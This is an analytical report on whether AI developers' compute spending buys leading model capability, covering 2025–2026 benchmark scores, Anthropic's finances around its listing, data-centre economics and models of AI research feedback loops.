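The companies with the best models all have access to enormous computing power, but the biggest spender among them often doesn't lead. Comparing models that several companies release at about the same time on very different budgets works as a rough natural experiment, because it removes much of the effect of shared progress, which makes trends over time hard to interpret. But the companies also differ in their staff, data and aims, and only about ten are worth comparing.

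### Spending and scores in 2026

The scores in this table are from Epoch AI's data up to May 2026, and newer models have appeared since. The comparison for Zhipu comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

| Developer | Leading model | ECI | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 159 | $34 billion of total costs in 2025 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 157 | $195–205 billion of capex planned for 2026 (Alphabet) |
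| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 156 | $18.8 billion on compute, January–September 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155 | $135–145 billion of capex planned for 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 152 | No comparable figure |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, April 2026 | 150 | No comparable figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 150 | With MiniMax, less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 |
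| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147 | No comparable figure |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146 | No comparable figure |

The margins of error for the top four overlap, so their true order could easily be different.

Google's and Meta's capex is far larger than the sums for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is a poor measure of what Google and Meta spend on AI research. It also covers their older businesses and, at Google, cloud customers such as Anthropic. Developers that rent their machines have little capex. Some of Google's and Meta's capex pays for data centres that will open in later years, so that part can't have affected the quality of models already on sale.

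### Training compute in 2025

Training compute allows a closer comparison. Epoch AI has estimated it for several models from the first eight months of 2025, although it labels its GPT-5 and Grok 4 estimates speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 138 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
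| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version (Alibaba) | July | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133 |

Among these models, compute predicts the score poorly. GPT-5 scored highest with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute, and Qwen3 came within two points of Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the compute.

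On these estimates, GPT-5 also used about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stages that follow pre-training, and applied them to a smaller model. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment, and Epoch AI's Josh You said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

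Even so, GPT-4.5 may have improved about as much as expected from its extra pre-training. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, all released by Meta within eight months, to estimate how scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above that trend. On this account, larger pre-training runs still worked, but researchers had found cheaper ways to get the same improvement. The calculation assumes that GPT-4.5 used 10 times as much compute as GPT-4, but Epoch AI's estimates put the ratio at about 18, which makes GPT-4.5's scores less impressive.

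OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, even though GPT-5 used a smaller training run. Final training runs had taken only about a tenth of the company's research compute in 2024, so a smaller one doesn't mean that OpenAI was spending less. GPT-5 is good evidence that the largest final run needn't produce the best model, but weak evidence on whether a company can lead with a small research budget.

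### xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, came close to buying its way to the frontier. It quickly built very large clusters of chips, and Grok 3 used about 12 times as much training compute as Grok-2. Grok 3 scored 139 when OpenAI's o1 was already at 143. Five months later, Grok 4 drew level with OpenAI's o3, but GPT-5 overtook it within a month.

If xAI's methods had been as good as OpenAI's, Grok 4's extra compute should have put it roughly 8 to 13 ECI points ahead of GPT-5, based on the previous section's slopes of 4 and 6.5 points per log unit of compute. Instead it was nearly 3 points behind. Epoch AI's Anson Ho suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both inefficient for their size. Training a model at this scale is a hard engineering problem, which is why *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that access to large amounts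 of compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model.

Meta fell behind despite having plenty of compute. Its Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time. Nine months later, Llama 4 Maverick used about a seventeenth as much compute and scored 12 points below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had a larger version, Behemoth, but reportedly discussed abandoning it.

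Meta then hired many new researchers and planned to spend well over $100 billion on capital expenditures in 2026. Muse Spark, released that April, scored less than 3 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The money probably helped, but Meta changed its staff and its budget at the same time, so it's unclear which change contributed more to its recovery.

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company doing well with little compute. Its first major reasoning model, R1, came out about a month after the full version of o1. R1 scored 3 points lower and used perhaps a tenth of the compute. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3, the model underneath R1, at about $5.6 million, which is roughly what renting the chips for the final run would have cost. That figure excluded earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the cost of acquiring chips.

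No one outside DeepSeek knows the total of those omitted costs. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu, two other Chinese developers, spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so the true cost of DeepSeek's models was probably several times the published one. The final run was still very efficient. V3 scored 4 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, which was five months older and had used more than 11 times as much compute.

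### Why followers catch up

Followers can reach last year's level of performance for much less than the leaders paid. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the price of running models falls. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest market price per token. They then compared the models that offered the best performance for their price.

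The cost of reaching a fixed score fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. It also fell about 5-fold a year on a test of software repairs, but that estimate rests on only 13 data points, and there may have been no fall at all. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition both contributed. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so sellers have little room for a large profit margin. After adjusting for hardware prices, they attribute about a threefold annual fall to better methods.

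By contrast, the price of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher prices.

Prices across the market have fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared models' list prices with their estimated capability and found that the price per token, at constant capability, fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95 per cent interval, 10 to 59 per cent). All of the fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and the price at constant capability did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

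Customers care more about the price of a completed task than the price per token, since a model with cheap tokens may use a lot of them. Zhu's data don't establish that the price per task has fallen. The evidence is thin because the token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but says the new data can't test it. Emberson and Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach a given result, which is a better guide to what a follower can achieve than Zhu's index, which covers models of every price.

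Ideas also spread between companies. Researchers change jobs, talk to one another and work out methods from public hints. Even knowing that something is possible makes it worth trying. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1. But leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models. And even a follower that learned a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

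Followers can also train on the outputs of better models, a form of distillation. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent on competition mathematics, compared with 80 per cent for R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored 29 per cent. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. About 4 billion tokens can be enough for this kind of training, and Ho says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

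Ho finds distillation the most convincing explanation for how developers with little compute keep up, because it helps them much more than it helps the leaders. He guesses it cuts the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than on other work, and leading companies could restrict access to their best models.

### The "meek models" argument

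If followers keep getting cheaper access to old capabilities, the leaders' advantage might eventually disappear. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that this will happen by some measures, even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially. They use "meek" for models trained on a small, fixed budget.

They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Better hardware and methods make each dollar about 3.9 times as effective every year for both of them, so the large developer's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. Under a Chinchilla-style scaling law, the difference in loss after *t* years is:

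*A*(3.9ᵗ*C*)^−0.155 − *A*(14ᵗ*C*)^−0.155

Here *C* is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, and *A* is a constant. Both terms shrink towards zero, but the second shrinks faster, so the gap initially widens. It has to close once the first term is small too.

With their numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it is down to about 0.09, even though the large developer then spends about $336 million on each run. After twenty years it is about 0.01, but by then a single run would cost more than $100 trillion. The large developer's spending would have to stop growing long before that, but the gap would still close because shared progress would keep reducing both losses.

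When the gap peaks depends on the assumed rate of shared progress. That rate comes from the 2024 study, whose estimate Whitfill thinks may be nine times too high. With his correction, the gap would peak after nearly seven years instead of three. Gundlach and colleagues' data are also mixed. Models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use have moved closer to the best ones on MMLU-Pro. But when the researchers used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap seemed constant or growing.

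Their formula applies to predicting a fixed body of human text. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning could teach models skills that aren't in that text, and that a very small advantage may decide who wins in competitive situations.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), who include all three of the original researchers, show that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. Suppose a measure *P* rises with effective compute, which starts at *C* for both developers and grows each year by a factor *a* for the small developer and a larger factor *b* for the leader. They call *P* a meek metric if the leader's advantage after *t* years, *P*(*b*ᵗ*C*) − *P*(*a*ᵗ*C*), always tends to zero as *t* grows, and a mighty metric otherwise.

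Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because the gap closes as both developers approach that limit. For a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log *C*), which is itself extremely slow. If *P* is log *C*, the gap grows by ln(*b*/*a*) every year.

The same two models can therefore look nearly equal when measured by their success rate on single steps and very different when measured by the length of task they can complete. Suppose one makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and the other on 0.1 per cent. Their success rates on single steps are 99 and 99.9 per cent. But if one mistake ruins the whole task, the first model has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and the second has an even chance of completing one of 693.

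How long a lead lasts therefore depends on what customers need. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. For those tasks, heavy spending gives a company only a temporary advantage. But customers who want to hand over longer and longer projects will keep finding the most expensive model worth paying for.

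Fogelson and colleagues mention several complications. Leading companies may keep their best methods secret, which would slow everyone else down. Some rewards, such as a contract for the best model, go only to whoever is ahead, so even a tiny lead can be valuable. Their theorems describe the long run, so leaders could pull further ahead for years before the gap starts to close.

### How far behind open-weight models are

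Epoch AI reported in May that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January 2026. In October 2025, it had put the gap at about three months, or 7 points.

The ECI rises roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so if open-weight developers' budgets had stayed constant while the leaders' grew 3.6-fold a year, the gap should have widened by 5 to 8 points a year. It has grown more slowly so far, probably because open-weight developers have also increased their compute and learned from the leaders. Some of them, such as OpenAI and Meta, have large budgets, so the open-weight lag is only a rough measure of how much a small budget limits capability. Since 2023, Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed US models by 4 to 14 months, and by seven months on average.

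Open models may lag by more than four months. The post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. Some of that difference may come from outside hosting services that run open models badly. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

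High benchmark scores don't guarantee that a model can do useful work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that no one used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

All of these figures measure how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. As the blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this is different from how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level. The second period could be longer than the first if the leaders start using much more compute.

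### Whether spending is necessary or sufficient

Heavy spending has so far been necessary to hold the lead. Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, where the leading developers have had far more compute than their Chinese rivals. Ho thinks followers probably can't overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute, although he doesn't rule it out if one of them makes a major breakthrough. Heavy spending is much less necessary for reaching a level that others have already reached. A developer that can wait several months can often get there with a fraction of the compute, though this depends partly on the leaders having paid for the research first.

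High spending is not enough to secure the best model. Llama 4 and Grok 4 came from companies with ample compute, but neither kept its developer at the front. The 809-model study likewise found large differences in how efficiently developers use their compute. These comparisons can't establish how much of the leaders' success came from their money, because companies with good models also find it easier to raise more.

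## Do the financial returns pay for the next round of spending?

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue covered all but about $1.3 billion of its operating costs, including research. The companies that build data centres have far more to earn back, and several are raising outside money to keep building. The next round of spending is therefore partly a bet on future revenue.

### Who receives the money

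Anthropic pays most of its revenue to other companies. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 55 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure, most of it rented, and at least another 17 cents on fees to partners, including the cloud companies that resell Claude.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their cloud services, bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, as Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) reported in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*. In 2025 the fee was about 16 cents per dollar of sales, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). At that rate, the resellers would have earned about $1.3 billion in the first half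 of 2026, but Anthropic's partner fees rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Either the resellers' share has gone up or other partners received much of the increase.

Anthropic also depends on a few large customers, though less than it did in 2025. Its two biggest each accounted for 12 per cent of revenue that year, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10 per cent and the top five accounted for about 25 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The resellers may be a bigger risk than any one customer, because they handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales, can see its prices and have their own AI models to promote.

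Chip makers such as Nvidia usually get paid when they deliver the hardware, while the cloud companies that buy it need several years to earn back the cost. If demand for AI disappoints, the cloud companies therefore stand to lose more on equipment they already own. But some chip makers have taken on part of that risk by investing in their customers or guaranteeing debt.

### Anthropic's results up to its listing

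Auditors check the annual figures in a registration statement, but the 2026 figures are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion |
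| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Based on the published totals, it then fell to about $1.72 in the third quarter. Compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion that quarter and revenue by $5.4 billion, so each extra dollar of compute came with only about $1.26 of extra revenue. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the ratio rises when demand beats the forecast, then falls if the company has to rent more at short notice.

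Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But its margin excluding donations and share-based pay still fell from 19 to 15 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

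Growth slowed as well, from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, but growth would have been only about 52 per cent without them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames the slowdown on a weak run of Claude models and a strong rival from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again. The early evidence doesn't support him. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 23 per cent, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, according to the research firm Sacra.

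Anthropic's net losses of $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter came mostly from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes become worth more to the investors, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss for Anthropic. The losses are therefore a poor measure of its business. Its day-to-day operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the same nine months.

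### Whether revenue can cover the next bills

Anthropic's commitments include $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. If its other costs, excluding the donation charge, stay at their third-quarter level, they will add about $23 billion. Anthropic would then need about $93 billion of revenue over the year to cover these costs.

Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. To reach $93 billion over the next four quarters, revenue would have to grow by about 13 per cent a quarter. The true requirement is somewhat higher, because partner fees rise with sales. If revenue kept growing at 47 per cent a quarter, it would total about $195 billion.

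Even with no growth, Anthropic could pay these bills from its reserves. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*, and has since raised most of a further $107 billion by selling shares.

The following years are harder to cover. The commitments average about $106 billion a year through 2030. If other costs stayed the same, Anthropic would need about 60 per cent more revenue than it was earning in October to meet them. According to the Hindustan Times, Amodei said early in 2026 that the company would go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold revenue growth in a year but got only fivefold.

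Anthropic can cancel its SpaceX contract from early 2027, which would reduce these payments by about $37 billion a year once all the capacity is running. But SpaceX can cancel on the same terms, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it needs it most.

### How much the data centres have to earn

The companies that own the data centres face a similar calculation on a larger scale. Suppose they spend $750 billion on assets that last five years, roughly what the four largest companies planned to invest in 2026. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the assets have to bring in this much cash every year:

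750 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $198 billion

Of that, $150 billion a year repays the original investment, and the other $48 billion is the return to investors. Changing the assumptions gives quite different answers:

| Assumption changed | Cash needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | $198 billion |
| Assets last 3 years | $302 billion |
| Assets last 8 years | $141 billion |
| Investors accept 5 per cent | $173 billion |
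| Investors want 15 per cent | $224 billion |
| Half the money buys buildings that last 20 years | $143 billion |
| Assets earn nothing in the first of their five years | $260 billion in each of the other four |
| Earnings fall by 20 per cent a year | $282 billion in the first year, $116 billion in the fifth |

The useful life of the chips matters more than the cost of capital over these ranges. Chips may keep working for many years, but their rental price falls as newer chips make computation cheaper. Delays in getting a building or a power connection are also expensive, because the chips lose value while unused.

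The $198 billion must remain after the owner has paid for electricity, staff and maintenance. If those costs take 40 per cent of revenue, the assets need to bring in $330 billion a year. The $198 billion also covers only one year's investment. If companies spend $750 billion every year, they will eventually own five years' worth of assets, which need to yield nearly $1 trillion a year after those costs.

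Anthropic was paying for compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter, which is about a fifth of $198 billion, even before subtracting its suppliers' costs. But cloud companies also earn income by renting the same kinds of machines to thousands of other businesses, and Meta can profit from AI that sells more advertising, even if it charges no one for a model. Comparing capex with AI developers' revenue alone therefore makes the shortfall look too large.

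### Debt and circular financing

A cloud company can report growing profits while running short of cash. If it spends $200 billion on equipment that lasts five years, its accounts show a cost of about $40 billion a year, but the whole $200 billion leaves the company as it pays its suppliers. The money left after such purchases is called free cash flow. When investment grows faster than the business, free cash flow can fall even as sales rise, and the company has to use savings, borrow or issue shares to keep investing at the same pace.

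Large companies were raising outside money in late October. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion, and SpaceX signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion, according to the Hindustan Times.

Some of the borrowing for Anthropic's chips doesn't appear as Anthropic's debt. In these deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees much of the debt, so it could have to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying rent. The first deal raised $35 billion, and in October Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion. The value of such leases that Anthropic had signed but not yet started using rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026.

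Suppliers also invest in Anthropic. Amazon has put in about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more. Anthropic has in turn committed at least $110 billion to Amazon and about $121 billion to Google. When Anthropic listed in November, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

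Critics call these arrangements circular because a supplier can pay for its own sales. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends all of it on the chip maker's products, the chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue even though no outside customer has paid anything.

There is little sign that circular ties have produced much of Anthropic's spending so far. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Its operations brought in more cash than they used, so customers were paying the running costs. The ties matter more for the contracts Anthropic has signed for future years, which it can't yet cover from revenue.

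Google's financial ties to Anthropic also concentrate its risk. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Google could lose money on its Anthropic shares, cloud contract and resale fees at the same time.

### What customers get for their money

The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive" after they invested in AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that concern about costs was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Such surveys depend on managers' estimates, and cost savings don't include benefits such as extra sales or faster product development.

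Companies have not cut back overall. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the quarter after the survey came out. Its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent at the end of September, which means that existing customers were paying roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. They probably would not have increased their spending so much if they got nothing from it. But some may still be experimenting or afraid of falling behind their competitors, so their purchases can't show whether AI has made them more profitable.

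When the software company Zapier polled 500 US executives, 47 per cent of enterprises said they would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, according to ITPro. This dependence gives suppliers some protection against losing customers quickly, but it isn't evidence that their products save customers more than they cost.

Falling prices may benefit customers more than AI developers. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. A customer who switches would have to buy about two thirds more tasks to keep Anthropic's revenue the same. Better models could therefore be worth a great deal to customers without bringing in enough money to pay for the next generation.

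### What investors disagree about

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes fell to seven-month lows, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

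Technology shares fell in October amid concern that AI spending was outpacing demand, and reports of Anthropic's slower growth made the fall worse. By November, investors were also worried about debt, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left the company. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so these falls don't prove that the spending has failed, but they do make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares.

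The optimists' best evidence is that Claude costs little to run compared with what customers pay. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving paying customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. It kept 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. Demand exceeded supply throughout, so more compute might have brought in more sales. On this view, Anthropic has a very profitable business and chooses to spend the profits on research.

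The sceptics can reply that Anthropic has little choice but to keep spending on research. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, so a developer that stopped improving its models might soon have to cut its prices or lose customers. Research would then be a cost of staying in business, and the 85 cents would greatly overstate Anthropic's profitability. To settle this, one would have to compare everything the developer spent to create each model with what the model earned before a rival or a successor replaced it. Anthropic doesn't publish the figures needed.

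Talley Leger, chief market strategist at The Wealth Consulting Group, likes Anthropic's prospects with business customers but thinks its shares may be too expensive. Investors valued the company at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. If it pays no dividends, it has to be worth about $3.2 trillion in five years to give them a return of 10 per cent a year. At 25 times annual profit, that value would require a profit of almost $130 billion a year. Anthropic's operating profit in its best quarter so far was equivalent to about $4 billion a year.

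Lenders seem cautious too. According to Digitec, the investment company Blackstone expects rating agencies to give Anthropic BB+, just below investment grade. That would raise the interest Anthropic has to pay on bonds.

### What slower spending would do to capability

If revenue or investors' confidence fell short, companies would have to buy less compute. Whitfill and colleagues tried to forecast what that would do to METR's time horizon. They found that the horizon *Y* rises roughly as a power of training compute *C* times algorithmic efficiency *A*:

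*Y* ∝ (*A* × *C*)^0.45

Efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β, where *E* is experimental compute, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The growth rate can stay constant only if *E*^λ and *A*^β rise at the same pace, so efficiency ends up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate *g*, then:

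growth rate of the time horizon = 0.45 × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

This is why halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate at OpenAI, so the number multiplying *g* should be close to 1. In the model, a little under half of compute's effect therefore comes from larger training runs, and the rest comes from better methods that researchers find through experiments.

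Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which the press reported in 2025. The projection stays close to the historical trend until about 2028, then growth slows. On that projection, they forecast that models will do month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the trend continued. Models would reach 80 per cent reliability on such tasks seven years later than if the trend continued.

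The slowdown delays harder goals for longer because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months until the end of 2028 and every 14 months after that. A capability that would have arrived at the end of 2029 arrives a year late, and one that would have arrived at the end of 2032 arrives four years late.

Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If hiring continues at its usual pace while compute growth halves, time horizon growth falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Diminishing returns to training compute would matter more. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the slight levelling off in the Llama and Qwen models, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

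The dates in these forecasts are probably too late. They assume that the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, but the ECI has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, which is equivalent to the time horizon doubling about every four months. OpenAI's projection is also out of date, and the largest cloud companies have raised their spending plans since it was made. The proportional effect is more useful than the dates, but it depends on the assumption that experimental compute limits research. If AI systems can do much of researchers' work without a matching increase in experiments, progress could continue for longer after spending slows.

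Even constant spending would buy more computing power each year, because chips improve. Suppose compute has been rising 4.5-fold a year, and spending then stops growing while a dollar buys 35 per cent more computation each year. On a logarithmic scale, compute would grow at a fifth of its former rate. In the model, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double about every three years.

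A temporary fall in share prices would have a smaller effect, at least on a company with large reserves. Anthropic could pay its commitments for several years from the money it has already raised. Developers without such reserves would have to cut back sooner. Data centres also take years to start operating after contracts are signed, so if companies ordered less today, much of the effect on training would come later.

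### Why spending growth has to slow eventually

The four largest companies plan to increase capex from $410 billion in 2025 to about $730 billion in 2026. If capex kept growing by nearly 80 per cent a year while the US economy grew by 5 per cent a year from about $31 trillion, it would exceed US output in about seven years and world output two or three years after that. Investment can't come close to these levels unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, so at some point its growth will have to slow.

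Practical limits could slow growth sooner. The first $417 billion of Anthropic's long-term commitments covered 3.5 gigawatts of dedicated computing capacity, according to Business Standard. That is nearly twice what OpenAI had in 2025, and roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Whitfill and colleagues cite work by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, who expect compute growth to slow because ever larger projects take longer to complete.

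Local opposition can add to these delays. The Korea Times described the Democrats who won the US midterm elections in November as sceptical of data centres, and suggested that AI had contributed to their victory. Officials who refuse a permit or a grid connection can leave a company with expensive chips and nowhere to run them, even though its budget is unchanged. In the example above, losing one of the chips' five years raised the cash needed in each remaining year from $198 billion to $260 billion.

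When chips and power are scarce, part of any extra spending pays for higher prices instead of more compute, as Anthropic found when it rented capacity at short notice. If many companies cut their budgets at once, prices would probably fall, so the compute they could buy would shrink by less than their spending.

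## When would AI research speed itself up?

If growth in AI spending has to slow, progress will probably slow too, unless AI systems do enough of the research to make up the difference. In economists' models, AI progress can accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if each improvement speeds up the search for the next one more than using up the easier ideas slows it down.

### Why better machines need not cause an explosion

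In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems.

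Loops like this are common. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, but this has not caused runaway progress in chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that ideas get harder to find in that industry and in others. AI researchers have also used up some easy gains that can be made only once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

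Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a simple example to show how the loop can either slow down or accelerate. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing.

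Now suppose the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers. They would take 1.5 months and a little over one month, and if the pattern continued forever, an infinite number of doublings would fit into eight months. In both cases, ideas get harder to find and the AI workforce doubles each time, but the number of papers needed for each doubling triples in the first case and rises by only half in the second.

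### How efficiency affects its own growth

Cunningham and colleagues build up their model of AI research in stages, starting from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *L* the number of researchers. Then:

increase in *A* per year = *δ* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *δ* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling the staff less than doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

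Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to *L*^λ/*A*^β. If λ and β are both 0.6 and the staff stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a third. To keep the growth rate constant, the company would have to double its staff every time efficiency doubled.

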